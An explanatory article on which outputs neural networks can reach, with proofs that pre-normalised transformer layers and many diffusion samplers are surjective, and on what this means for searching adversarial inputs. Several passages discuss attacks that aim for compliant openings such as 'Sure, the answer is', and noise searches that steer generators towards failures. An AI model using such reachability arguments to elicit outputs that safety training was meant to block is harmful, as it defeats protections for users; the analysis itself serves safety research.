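# Which outputs a neural network can reach, and what this means for adversarial input search

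## What does it mean for a network to reach an output?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. The trained network can reach an output if some input produces it. If a function can reach every possible output, it is called surjective, or onto. This matters for AI safety because developers train language models, image generators and robot controllers to avoid certain outputs. If the network is surjective, each of those outputs still has an input that produces it.

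### The network as a fixed function

Modern generative models have between a billion and a trillion weights, according to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026). They have a stack of layers, each of which takes in a list of vectors and outputs another list of the same size. In a language model, the software makes the first list by splitting text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding.

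Attention is the step at which positions in the text exchange information. The new vector at each position is a weighted average of transformed vectors from the positions it can draw on, and the network computes the averaging weights from the vectors themselves. A small network then processes each position separately. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers that each perform these two steps.

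A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + f(x), so the inner layer f only computes a correction to x. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result to a standard length, so its output has limited length however long the input is. Most current language models normalise only the inner layer's input, computing x + f(norm(x)), an arrangement called pre-normalisation.

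A language model turns its last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the mapping from prompt to reply is also a fixed function. If the rule draws tokens at random, the mapping is still a fixed function only if the random numbers are counted as part of the input.

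### Image, pre-image and reachable set

The image of a function is the set of all outputs it can produce. A pre-image of an output is an input that produces it; an output may have one, many or none. A function is surjective onto a set when every member of the set has a pre-image.

A claim that a function is surjective has to name the set it is surjective onto. The absolute value |x| is surjective onto the numbers from zero upwards, but not onto all real numbers, because it is never negative. The function x + tanh(x) is surjective onto all real numbers. The term tanh(x) always lies between −1 and 1, so the sum follows x to arbitrarily large positive and negative values, and because it is continuous, it takes every value in between. The output 1, for instance, has a pre-image near 0.52. This function has the same form as a residual connection around a bounded layer, and the theorem that pre-normalised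 layers reach every vector extends the idea to many dimensions.

A composition of surjective functions is also surjective. In a network of surjective layers, any chosen output has a pre-image under the last layer, which in turn has a pre-image under the layer before it, and so on back to the network's input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) use this property in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* to draw conclusions about whole networks by studying their layers separately.

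Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems over time, has terms for what a system already under way can reach. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to conversations with a model. They fix an opening prompt, a set of allowed user inputs, a number of turns and a measured property of the reply, such as its length in characters. The reachable set contains every value of that property that some sequence of allowed inputs can produce. The controllable set contains only the values reachable from every opening prompt. It can be much smaller, because a value is excluded if even one opening prompt makes it unreachable.

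### What a claim of reach leaves open

Which outputs a network can produce depends on which inputs are allowed. For example, if x in x + tanh(x) can be any real number, the image is the whole real line. If x must stay between −1 and 1, the image is the interval from about −1.76 to 1.76. If x must stay within 0.1 of zero, the outputs stay within about 0.2 of zero. If x must be a whole number, the outputs are isolated points, with none between 0 and about 1.76. Network inputs are restricted in similar ways. A camera supplies pixel values on a bounded grid, a chat window accepts only tokens, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can make only small changes to an existing picture. Jiang and Haghtalab prove their language-model results for embedding vectors that can be chosen freely, and they state that the theorems do not directly cover attacks by text prompt.

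Whether a network can reach an output also depends on how close it has to get. If x must be a whole number, x + tanh(x) never equals 1, but it comes within 0.8 of it. For properties on a continuous scale, Cheng and colleagues count a value as reached if some output lies within a chosen margin of it, such as a formality score within 0.05 of one third.

The target may also be a region instead of a single output, in which case one may need to reach all of the region or only some member of it. An engineer who wants to adjust how formal a model's replies are needs the whole range, while an attacker usually needs far less. Many attacks on language models aim only for a reply that opens with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", and let the model continue from there. Knowing that a network is not surjective therefore gives little assurance of safety. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, the network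 might miss only harmless outputs and still have an input for every harmful one.

Finally, an input can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it. Even deciding whether a small network is surjective can be slow. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) treats networks with two layers, a single output number and the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Constant offsets don't affect the answer, and without them doubling the input doubles the output, so the network is surjective exactly when it gives a positive output for some input and a negative output for another. An input with a non-zero output can be found quickly, but the paper's algorithm for checking whether the opposite sign ever occurs takes time that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions or of hidden units, whichever gives the shorter time.

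The difficulty of the search depends partly on access to the network. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and observe outputs, as users of a commercial chatbot do. With white-box access, the person also has the weights and can compute how the output would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. White-box access also lets a person write directly into the network's internal vectors, called activations, while it runs, which is easy to confuse with searching better. Activation steering does this by adding a chosen vector to the activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* against taking the success of steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning seems fair, because steering and prompting draw on different sets of inputs.

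### Why some output spaces are too large to fill

For some numbers of inputs and outputs, we can rule out surjectivity without looking at the weights. For example, a network with one input number and two output numbers traces a curve in the plane as its input moves along a line. Suppose the network never stretches distances by more than some factor L. If we divide a stretch of input of length 1 into N equal pieces, the outputs from each piece fit inside a disc of radius L/N, and the N discs together have an area of at most πL²/N. This bound approaches zero as N grows, so the outputs from the whole stretch have zero area. The input line consists of countably many such stretches (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), so the full curve also has zero area and cannot cover the plane.

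*On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the argument for any number of dimensions. The inputs can be viewed as a flat sheet inside the larger output space, so balls of arbitrarily small total volume ε can cover them. The outputs then fit into balls of total volume at most L^m·ε, where m is the number of output dimensions.

The limit on stretching is necessary. Mathematicians have known for more than a century of continuous curves that pass through every point of a square, and *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) uses such curves to show that a lower-dimensional input space is not an obstacle in itself. But these curves are not differentiable, and ordinary networks cannot produce them. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved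 that a network built from affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) and the usual nonlinearities has an image of zero volume if it has fewer inputs than outputs. They studied image generators that turn a short vector of random numbers into a picture with far more pixel values. Such a generator can exactly produce almost none of the conceivable pictures.

The dimension argument excludes exact coverage, but it is little help in determining whether a network can get within some tolerance of a target. In *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, Bailey and Telgarsky (2018) construct one-input ReLU networks whose output zigzags so densely that it passes near every point of a square or a cube. They measure the error as the average distance the network's outputs would have to move to be spread evenly over the cube. This error falls exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially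 with the number of units, but they prove that no finite network of this type brings it to zero.

Having at least as many input dimensions as output dimensions does not guarantee that a network can reach every output. For example, |x| has one input and one output but never outputs a negative number. Transformer layers keep the dimension constant, so the problem of too few input dimensions does not arise inside them.

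It arises in another form at the prompt. A vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of each length, and we can list them all from shortest to longest. Each prompt yields one activation vector at a given layer and position. We can put a ball of volume ε/2 around the first vector in the list, ε/4 around the second, ε/8 around the third, and so on. The balls cover every vector that a prompt can produce, and their total volume is at most ε, which again can be as small as we like. Prompts therefore reach only a set of zero volume in activation space, and Mishra and colleagues describe the rest as holes. Cheng and colleagues call the corresponding limit on outputs the discrete bottleneck. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write at most about 10^47 different texts of ten tokens, so a score computed from such a text can take at most that many values, even if its scale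 is continuous.

This counting argument does not show that any particular sentence is unreachable, because sentences are also countable and there are more than enough prompts to assign a different one to each sentence. Whether prompts actually elicit these sentences has to be measured.

Volume arguments for and against reachability assume a network that computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware stores each number in a limited number of bits, so the set of outputs a network can reach is always finite. The proof by Mishra and colleagues does not extend to models with such rounded values. In practice, the size of a gap between reachable outputs matters more than whether a gap exists.

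### "Almost always surjective"

A theorem about one trained network would not cover the network produced by the next training run. A theorem about every possible setting of the weights would usually be false, because many architectures output a constant when all weights are zero. Knowing that some weights make an architecture surjective would also help little, since training might never find them.

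Jiang and Haghtalab therefore make their claim about nearly all weights. They call an architecture almost always surjective if, for all weights outside a set of zero volume, every output outside a set of zero volume has a pre-image. In the simplest case, the function w·x with a single weight w is surjective for every w except 0, which is a point of zero length on the line of possible weights. In an attention layer, the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging plays a similar role to w. If this matrix is not invertible, the layer cannot reach some outputs, but non-invertible matrices have zero volume among all matrices.

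They make this choice because the outcome of training depends on the data, the optimiser, the loss function and a good deal of chance, and the training methods may include ones nobody has invented yet. They treat the final weights as a random draw from a high-dimensional space. If the draw is spread over that space, it has zero probability of landing in a set of zero volume, whatever the other details of the training.

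The "if" is the weak point, because some procedures do aim at the exceptional set. An engineer who compresses a layer by replacing its matrix with one of lower rank deliberately makes it non-invertible. Ordinary training tends towards matrices that are only nearly of low rank, and Jiang and Haghtalab reply that such matrices are still invertible. This is correct, but, as they acknowledge, some outputs of a trained network may require inputs unlike any it receives in use. For example, with w = 0.001 the function w·x still reaches every output, but it takes an input of 1,000 to produce an output of 1.

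An architecture that is *not* almost always surjective has some region of weights, with positive volume, where the network misses a positive volume of outputs. Outside that region, the network may well be surjective, so a given trained model could be surjective or not.

### Non-zero probability is not surjectivity

Language models give every token a probability above zero, whatever the prompt, a property statisticians call full support. This means random sampling could produce any text, but it doesn't settle which outputs a network can reach, because the probability of a given text can be extremely small. A text of 50 tokens, each with probability one in ten thousand, has probability 10^−200.

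Greedy decoding can rule out a token even when its probability is never zero. Suppose a toy model has three tokens, A, B and C, whose embeddings are the numbers −1, 0 and 1. The network computes a number b, multiplies it by each embedding to get three scores, and converts the scores into probabilities. B's score is always 0. If b is positive, C scores highest, and if b is negative, A does. At b = 0 all three tie, and B's probability reaches its maximum of one third. Every token always has nonzero probability, so the model has full support, but greedy decoding can produce B only if an arbitrary tie-breaking rule selects it at b = 0.

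In this example, the network cannot reach B even if it is surjective onto all values of b. So surjectivity onto the last vector does not guarantee that a network can reach every token. Jiang and Haghtalab add the condition that a token's embedding must have a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's embedding. A and C meet this condition, but B does not. If a token meets it, the token's probability approaches 1 as the last vector becomes a larger multiple of the token's embedding. In the toy model, C's probability is already above 99 per cent at b = 5. A surjective network has some input that leads to any such last vector, although the input may be a list of embedding vectors that no text produces.

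## Why can some networks produce every output vector?

Most current language models are stacks of layers of the form x + f(norm(x)), and every such layer is surjective, meaning it can produce every output vector. The correction f(norm(x)) has a limited size however large x becomes, while x can be any vector. Jiang and Haghtalab proved surjectivity for every continuous f, so it holds whether f is an attention step or a small per-position network, and whatever weights f has after training. One of their two proofs finds the required input as a fixed point of another function, and the other counts pre-images.

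### The fixed-point proof

Layer normalisation follows the formula

norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / |x − x̄| + β

Here x̄ is the average of the entries of x, |·| is the length of a vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and γ and β are vectors of trained weights. The fraction has length 1, so norm(x) has length at most |γ| + |β|. Most software rescales a vector with d entries to length √d instead of 1, which raises the bound but does not affect the argument.

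All normalised vectors therefore lie in one closed ball. A continuous function is bounded on a closed ball, so there is a number M such that f(norm(x)) has length at most M for every x.

A pre-image of a target vector y is a vector x with x + f(norm(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(norm(x)). If we define F(x) = y − f(norm(x)), then a pre-image of y is a vector x with F(x) = x, called a fixed point of F.

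The length of F(x) is at most |y| + M, so F maps the closed ball of radius M + |y| + 1 around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a closed ball to itself has at least one fixed point. A fixed point of F is an input that produces y. Since y was arbitrary, the layer is surjective.

In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem is easy to see. The ball is the interval from −R to R, and the graph of F starts on or above the diagonal y = x at the left end and finishes on or below it at the right end. Because F is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point. The theorem is much harder to prove in higher dimensions.

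A layer with a single entry illustrates the proof. Let norm(x) = x/√(x² + 1) and f(u) = −4u, so that g(x) = x − 4x/√(x² + 1). The correction never exceeds 4 in absolute value, so for the target 0.5 the proof uses the interval from −5.5 to 5.5 and the map F(x) = 0.5 + 4x/√(x² + 1). If we start at 0 and apply F repeatedly, we get 0.5, 2.29, 4.17 and 4.39. The values then settle near 4.40, which is a pre-image of 0.5.

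Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but gives no method for finding it, and this procedure can fail. With f(u) = 4u instead, 0.5 has a pre-image near 0.10, but repeatedly applying F eventually gives values that alternate between about 4.34 and −3.40.

Every input x that produces y satisfies x = y − f(norm(x)), so it lies within a distance M of y. A very long target vector therefore needs a very long input vector.

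### Why the layer has to be continuous

Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions, and the formula for layer normalisation above is not quite continuous. Its denominator is zero when all entries of x are equal. Two nearly identical vectors on opposite sides of such a point can have very different normalised versions.

This gap can make a layer non-surjective. In one dimension, x/|x| is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so the layer x + 4x/|x| produces only outputs above 4 or below −4. In more dimensions, the same formula misses every vector of length 4 or less.

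Real implementations avoid division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the function continuous. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2023) describes an image generator that adds 0.0001 under the square root. With the same constant, the one-entry layer becomes x + 4x/√(x² + 0.0001), which is surjective. It produces the output 2 from an input of about 0.006, and all outputs between −4 and 4 come from inputs between about −0.06 and 0.06. Without the constant, the layer could not produce any of these outputs.

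### Counting pre-images with signs

The second proof uses the Brouwer degree, which adds up a sign, +1 or −1, for each pre-image of a target inside some region. In one dimension, this is the sign of the function's slope at the pre-image. In more dimensions, it is the sign of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives. A positive determinant means that the function preserves orientation near the point, and a negative one means that it flips orientation, as a mirror does. If the degree is not zero, the target has at least one pre-image.

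For the layer g(x) = x − 4x/√(x² + 1) and the target 0.5, there are three pre-images:

| Pre-image of 0.5 | Slope of g | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| −3.33 | 0.90 | + |
| −0.17 | −2.83 | − |
| 4.40 | 0.96 | + |

The signs add up to 1, so the degree is 1.

We can know this total without finding the pre-images, because the degree stays the same when one function changes gradually into another, as long as no pre-image of the target crosses the boundary of the region. Jiang and Haghtalab start from the function that returns x unchanged and gradually add the correction, using x + t·f(norm(x)) with t going from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the target y has exactly one pre-image, y itself, with a positive sign, so the degree is 1. They choose a ball whose radius R is larger than |y| + M. On its boundary the input has length R and the correction can shorten it by at most M, so the output is always longer than y. No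 pre-image of y can therefore cross the boundary, and the degree is still 1 at t = 1.

In the example, the single pre-image at 0.5 moves right as t increases. At t ≈ 0.52, two new pre-images appear together near −0.79 and then move apart. One has a positive sign and the other a negative sign, so they cancel in the total.

Unlike the fixed-point proof, the degree also shows that if g is smooth, almost every target has an odd number of pre-images, because an even number of +1s and −1s cannot add up to 1. In the example, targets between about −1.87 and 1.87 have three pre-images and targets outside that range have one. An attacker may therefore have several quite different inputs that produce the same output vector. Degree arguments also work for some layers without a bounded correction, such as linear attention, a simplified form of attention.

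### From one layer to a whole transformer

Neither proof uses the exact formula for layer normalisation. Both need only a normaliser that is continuous and has a bounded output. Jiang and Haghtalab name three alternatives that qualify:

- RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without first subtracting the average
- GroupNorm, which normalises groups of channels in image networks
- DyT, which squashes each entry into a fixed range with the tanh function

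The fixed-point proof also covers a transformer layer, whose input is a list of vectors, if we join the list into one long vector. For example, a list of 1,000 vectors with 4,000 entries each becomes a vector with 4 million entries. Each vector in the list is bounded after normalisation, so the joined vector is too, and the proof works in 4 million dimensions regardless of how the inner function mixes the positions.

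A block of a GPT-style transformer takes an input list a and computes c = a + attention(norm(a)). It then computes c + network(norm(c)), where network is the small network applied at each position. Both steps have the required form, so both are surjective, and so is any stack of such blocks.

Jiang and Haghtalab state this corollary for almost all weights, but their proof holds for all weights. Even when all weights are zero, each block returns its input, so it is still surjective. Safety training changes the weights but not the form of the layers, so it can change which inputs produce an output vector but cannot make any output vector unreachable.

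The analysis of a single block also bounds how far a whole stack of blocks can move a vector. Attention averages vectors of bounded length, so its output is bounded no matter how many positions there are. The per-position network also receives a bounded input, so its output is bounded too. Adding the bounds over all blocks gives a constant C that depends on the weights but not on the length of the list. Each output vector lies within distance C of the input vector at the same position, so the whole transformer also has the form "x plus a bounded continuous correction".

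The corollary assumes that the user can choose every input vector freely. A text prompt does not allow this, but running the model on one's own computer does, and Jiang and Haghtalab used gradient descent to find suitable vectors for the small language model GPT-2. The corollary also covers only a single pass through the network, so it does not apply to text generation, which takes a new pass for each token.

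The corollary also applies to the vectors that leave the last block. GPT-style models usually normalise these vectors once more before computing the token scores, which bounds their length. The network can still produce every vector that the final normalisation can output, because it can produce every input to that normalisation. But it can no longer make a token's probability approach 1 by scaling up the last vector. In the toy model with the tokens A, B and C, for example, C's probability cannot rise above about 67 per cent if normalisation keeps the last value b between −1 and 1. Greedy decoding still picks C for any positive b, so in this example the bound affects only random sampling.

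### Image generators

Diffusion models, the most common type of image generator, start from a vector of random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of steps. In each step, a network estimates how the current vector should change. Some versions add fresh noise at every step, but deterministic solvers do not, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture they produce. One can then ask which pictures can be produced from at least one starting noise vector.

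Jiang and Haghtalab write a step as x + s·v(x), where v is the network's output and s is the step size. They argue that the first layer of v is usually a normalisation, which makes v bounded. Every step is then surjective, and so is the whole series. They conclude that for any image, some starting noise will produce it, however the developers trained the model. If this is right, it also holds for any fixed prompt, so a request for a teapot could produce any other picture, given the right noise.

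The claim about the first layer does not match some well-known designs. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, which begins by cutting its input into patches and applying a linear map to each. This map does not limit the size of its outputs. However, the network ends with a layer normalisation followed by another linear map, as *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) also describes. The normalised vectors are bounded, and a linear map keeps them bounded, so the conclusion still holds for this design, but because of its last layers.

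Two details of real samplers do not change this. One is guidance, which strengthens the influence of a prompt or class label by combining the network's outputs with and without it. A fixed combination of bounded outputs is still bounded. The other is that the network often predicts the noise in the current vector instead of a direction of change. Under the formula for a deterministic step in *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), the new vector equals a positive constant times x plus another constant times the predicted noise. The constant multiplying x does not affect surjectivity, because one can divide the whole equation by it.

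It is less clear whether U-Nets, an older family of image networks, are surjective. Karras and colleagues started from a widely used U-Net called ADM, which applies group normalisation on the side branches but leaves long stretches of the main path without any. The values on this path kept growing during training. In their improved version, they removed all group normalisations, used a weaker kind of normalisation in the first half of the network, and removed the nonlinearity at the output. Picture quality improved, but the network no longer has a normalisation at the end to guarantee a bounded output. Such a network may still be surjective, but the theorem does not prove it. An unbounded correction can prevent surjectivity, as in the function x + |x|, which is never negative.

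Some recent models predict the finished picture directly, and for them the argument nearly breaks down. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, train a transformer on raw pixels in this way. They reason that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel combinations, so a network can predict them with less capacity than it needs to predict noise. Each step of their sampler moves the current vector part of the way towards the predicted picture:

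new vector = (1 − λ) × current vector + λ × predicted picture

The fraction λ is the step size divided by the time remaining. In the last step the two are equal, so λ is 1, the current vector drops out, and the output is the network's prediction. In one of their models, a linear map produces each patch of 3,072 pixel values from only 768 internal numbers. The possible patches form a flat sheet with at most 768 dimensions, which has zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional space of all patches. With this model, a sampler with λ = 1 in its last step would therefore be unable to produce almost all conceivable pictures.

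But to avoid dividing by zero, Li and He never divide by less than 0.05. With 50 equal steps of the simplest solver, λ in the last step is then 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so part of the current vector remains. Multiplying (1 − λ) over all 50 steps gives the share of the starting noise that remains in the final picture, about 1.4 per cent. This makes the sampler surjective if the predictions are bounded. Any part of a target picture that lies off the sheet then has to come from the starting noise, where it must be about 70 times as large. Surjectivity again depends on a constant that the developers added for numerical reasons. *DuSPiT* (2026) describes another pixel model that predicts the clean picture through a linear output layer, so the same question arises there.

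However, according to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all modern large image and video generators work on a compressed representation called a latent rather than directly on pixels. A separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. In the models of Peebles and Xie, a 256-by-256-pixel picture has 196,608 colour values, but its latent has 4,096 numbers. The diffusion process can reach every latent. The decoder has 48 times as many outputs as inputs, so by the dimension argument the pictures it can produce have zero volume among all possible pictures. For these systems, Jiang and Haghtalab's "any output image" has to mean any latent. The practical loss may be small, because developers train the decoder to reproduce ordinary pictures closely.

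### Noise that no random draw would produce

Software usually draws each entry of the starting noise at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem allows any starting vector, including vectors very different from noise drawn this way.

The squared length of such a noise vector is the sum of d squared entries. It has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for large d it varies little relative to its size, and the length is close to √d. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives that the standard deviation of the length is about 0.7, whatever the number of dimensions. For a latent with 4,096 numbers, √d is 64, and 99.7 per cent of draws have a length between about 61.9 and 66.1. The probability of a length above 70 is less than one in 10^15. *CCS* (2025) notes that starting from noise of the usual length is important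 for picture quality.

The surjectivity proofs place the required noise somewhere in a large ball but do not establish whether it has the typical length of random noise. Some targets require much longer noise. For example, if a generator's steps change a vector's length by at most 100 in total, a latent of length 1,000 needs a starting vector of length at least 900, which random sampling will never produce in practice. Targets of ordinary length may also need unusual noise. If developers remove a certain kind of picture from the training data, some noise still produces it, but there is no reason to expect this noise to resemble a random draw.

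A vector can have the right length and still not resemble random noise. For example, a vector of 4,096 ones has length exactly 64, but its entries are all the same. *NoiseTilt* (2026) notes that pre-trained generators can fail on noise of the correct length if its entries follow a pattern. High probability density doesn't guarantee a resemblance either. Seo and colleagues point out that the zero vector has a high density under the normal distribution, yet a random draw almost never lands near it because there is so little volume around it.

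One can estimate the noise that produces a particular picture by running a deterministic sampler backwards. *Not All Noises Are Created Equal* (2024) gives a formula for this. An exact reversal would need the network's output at the noisier vector, which is still unknown, so the formula uses the output at the current vector instead. The result is an approximate pre-image, and one can check whether its length and other statistics match those of a random draw.

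A search for noise that leads to a chosen result tends to leave the usual range of noise. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) therefore penalises noise whose length departs from √d. Seo and colleagues optimise up to about a million noise dimensions in video generators that predict what will happen after a robot acts. Without a restriction, their search could produce implausible videos, so they added penalties for unusual length, correlations between entries and an uneven spread of spatial frequencies.

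Even with these penalties, they could steer the predicted videos towards accidents and failed tasks. In driving and robot manipulation, their method detected 94 per cent of such outcomes, compared with 54 per cent for ordinary predictions. They also tested it on a simulated car whose steering command sometimes flips direction, where they knew which failures were possible, and the method steered towards failures only when these could happen. So some undesired outputs have pre-images among ordinary-looking noise, and a random draw could produce them. The surjectivity theorem doesn't distinguish these outputs from those that need noise no sampler would draw, because it guarantees only that each output has a pre-image.

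## Which layers leave outputs out of reach?

A pre-normalised layer can produce every vector because it adds a bounded correction to its input. Without the residual connection, the inner layer alone may miss some outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that both inner layers of a transformer, the small per-position network and softmax attention, can miss outputs in this way. They also prove that a simplified form of attention reaches almost every output without a residual connection.

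### ReLU, GeLU and LeakyReLU networks

The per-position network usually has two layers. It multiplies the input by a matrix W₁, adds an offset and applies a nonlinearity to each entry, which gives the values of the hidden units. It then multiplies these values by a second matrix W₂ and adds another offset.

With the ReLU nonlinearity, hidden units are never negative. Each output entry is a sum of the hidden units, weighted by one row of W₂, plus an offset. If all weights in that row are positive, the entry can never fall below its offset. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) − 5 is at least −5 for every x.

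GeLU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, goes below zero, but only to about −0.17. A row of all-positive weights therefore still sets a floor on its output, which is lower than the ReLU floor by about 0.17 times the sum of the weights. In the example, the floor moves from −5 to about −5.85.

Positive weights stay positive when they change slightly, so the settings with an all-positive row fill a nonzero volume. This proves that neither architecture is almost always surjective. The volume can be tiny, though. If the signs of the weights are random, a row for 3,000 hidden units is all positive with probability 2^−3000, or about 10^−903.

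An all-positive row is the easiest failure to prove, but there are others. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is a straight line with slope A far to the right and a straight line with slope B far to the left. The network is surjective exactly when A and B are both positive or both negative. Hidden units with a positive input weight determine A, and those with a negative input weight determine B. If the output weights have random signs, A and B are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs, so about half of such networks are not surjective, however many hidden units they have.

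LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant α instead of replacing them with zero, so a single unit can produce every real number. In a two-layer LeakyReLU network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, each hidden unit multiplies its input by either α or 1, and the diagonal matrix D contains these factors. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a network of this kind with equally many inputs and outputs is surjective if W₂DW₁ is invertible for every choice of factors between α and 1. The proof gradually changes the factor for negative inputs from 1, where the network is linear, to α. The condition prevents long input vectors from producing short outputs during this change, so the Brouwer degree stays the same.

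When W₁ and W₂ are square and invertible, the condition always holds, and *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation* (2023) notes that every step then has a continuous inverse. With more hidden units than inputs, the condition can fail even when the network is surjective. For example, with α = 0.1, two hidden units that both receive x and have output weights 1 and −0.5 compute half of LeakyReLU(x), which is surjective. The two units always have the same factor because they receive the same number, but the condition also covers unequal factors. W₂DW₁ is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 for the factors 0.1 and 0.5, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the factors 1 and 1, so it is zero for some pair in between and the condition fails.

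### Softmax attention

In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Let a₁ and a₂ be the first two input vectors and b₁ and b₂ the corresponding outputs of an attention layer. The layer has three trained matrices, K (key), Q (query) and V (value). The first position can draw only on itself, so b₁ = Va₁. The second output is an average:

b₂ = (1 − λ)·Va₁ + λ·Va₂

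With A = KᵀQ, the weights 1 − λ and λ are proportional to exp(a₁ᵀAa₂) and exp(a₂ᵀAa₂).

Suppose the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2, is negative definite, so xᵀAx is negative for every non-zero x. Suppose also that V is invertible and b₁ is bounded, so a₁ is bounded too. A long b₂ would require a long a₂. But as a₂ gets longer, the exponent a₂ᵀAa₂ becomes more negative in proportion to the square of its length, while a₁ᵀAa₂ changes at most in proportion to the length. The weight λ therefore shrinks much faster than Va₂ grows, and b₂ stays bounded. Pairs with a short b₁ and a very long b₂ are out of reach, and they fill a positive volume.

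With single numbers instead of vectors, we can take K = V = 1 and Q = −1. If b₁ = 0, then a₁ = 0 and b₂ = a₂/(1 + exp(a₂²)). b₂ is largest at a₂ ≈ 0.86, where it is about 0.28. At a₂ = 2 it is only about 0.04.

Negative definite matrices are rare among large random ones, but A doesn't have to be negative definite for attention to miss outputs. A single direction u with uᵀAu < 0 is enough. Since b₂ − b₁ = λV(a₂ − a₁), moving b₂ away from b₁ in the direction Vu requires moving a₂ away from a₁ in the direction u. If a₂ moves a distance s, the difference between the two exponents contains the term s²·uᵀAu, so λ again shrinks faster than s grows. Attention avoids this problem only if xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every x, which requires that no diagonal entry of A is negative. For random K and Q with d columns, the probability of this is at most 2^−d, which is less than one in 10^19 for d = 64. So a single attention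 head with random weights almost always misses a positive volume of outputs.

Real models run several heads in parallel and combine their results. Then b₂ − b₁ is no longer a multiple of one fixed matrix times a₂ − a₁, so we can't use this argument to determine whether the layer is surjective.

Averaging alone does not explain the failure. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that, for fixed value vectors Va₁, Va₂ and so on, the output of a head lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. But the inputs also determine the value vectors, so the hull changes with the inputs. In the example with single numbers, changing Q from −1 to 1 makes a large a₂ attend almost entirely to itself, and b₂ can then take any value. Outputs outside the hull do not prove surjectivity either. *MANAR* (2026) describes an attention variant with added memory in which often more than half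 of a layer's outputs lie outside the hull. This comparison takes the value vectors as given, so it does not determine what the layer can produce over all inputs.

### Linear attention

Retention, a simple form of linear attention, uses the products aⱼᵀAaᵢ directly as weights, without the exponential and without dividing by their sum:

bᵢ = Σⱼ (aⱼᵀAaᵢ)·Vaⱼ, summed over positions j up to i

A negative product now changes the sign of a contribution instead of shrinking it towards zero. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this layer is almost always surjective.

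We can find the inputs one position at a time. The first output, (a₁ᵀAa₁)·Va₁, grows with the cube of the length of a₁. To reach a target output b₁, let w = V⁻¹b₁. The required input a₁ is then w divided by the cube root of wᵀAw. This fails only if V is not invertible or wᵀAw is zero, and both exceptions have zero volume.

At each later position, the earlier inputs are already fixed. With x = Vaⱼ, the equation for the next input becomes f(x) = bⱼ, where

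f(x) = Mx + (xᵀNx)x

The matrix M depends on the earlier inputs, and N depends only on the weights. The function f is odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), so the non-zero pre-images of the zero vector come in pairs, x and −x. Both members of a pair contribute the same sign, +1 or −1, to the Brouwer degree. The zero vector maps to itself and contributes one more sign, so the degree at zero is odd. If f(x) becomes arbitrarily long whenever x does, every target has this same degree on a large enough ball. The degree is then non-zero, so every target has a pre-image.

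When x is a single number, f(x) = mx + nx³. With m = −3 and n = 1, the pre-images of 0 are 0 and ±√3. The slope is −3 at 0 and 6 at the other two, so the signs of the slopes (−1, +1 and +1) add up to 1. The target 1 has pre-images near −1.53, −0.35 and 1.88, and the signs of the slopes there also add up to 1.

In more dimensions, the output could fail to grow in a direction u where uᵀNu = 0, because the cubic term vanishes there. The linear term Mu still makes the output grow unless Mu is zero or cancels against the cubic term near that direction, which is possible only if Mu is a multiple of u. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for almost all matrices M of rank d or d − 1, no direction meets these conditions.

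This does not cover early positions, where M has a much lower rank. At position j, M is a sum of j − 1 rank-one matrices, so at position 2 it maps a (d − 1)-dimensional subspace to zero. If xᵀNx takes both signs on this subspace, it is also zero for some nonzero x there. Then f is zero at every multiple of that x, so it does not grow without bound in that direction.

The conclusion still holds, by a different argument. If we write c for xᵀNx, the equation becomes (M + cI)x = y, where I is the identity matrix. For all but finitely many exceptional values of c, this has exactly one solution x(c). We need a c for which the difference c − x(c)ᵀNx(c) is zero. The difference goes to −∞ as c goes to −∞ and to +∞ as c goes to +∞. For almost all weights and targets, whenever it diverges at an exceptional value, it goes to the same infinity on both sides. So between some neighbouring exceptional values,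 or beyond the outermost ones, it rises from −∞ to +∞ and crosses zero.

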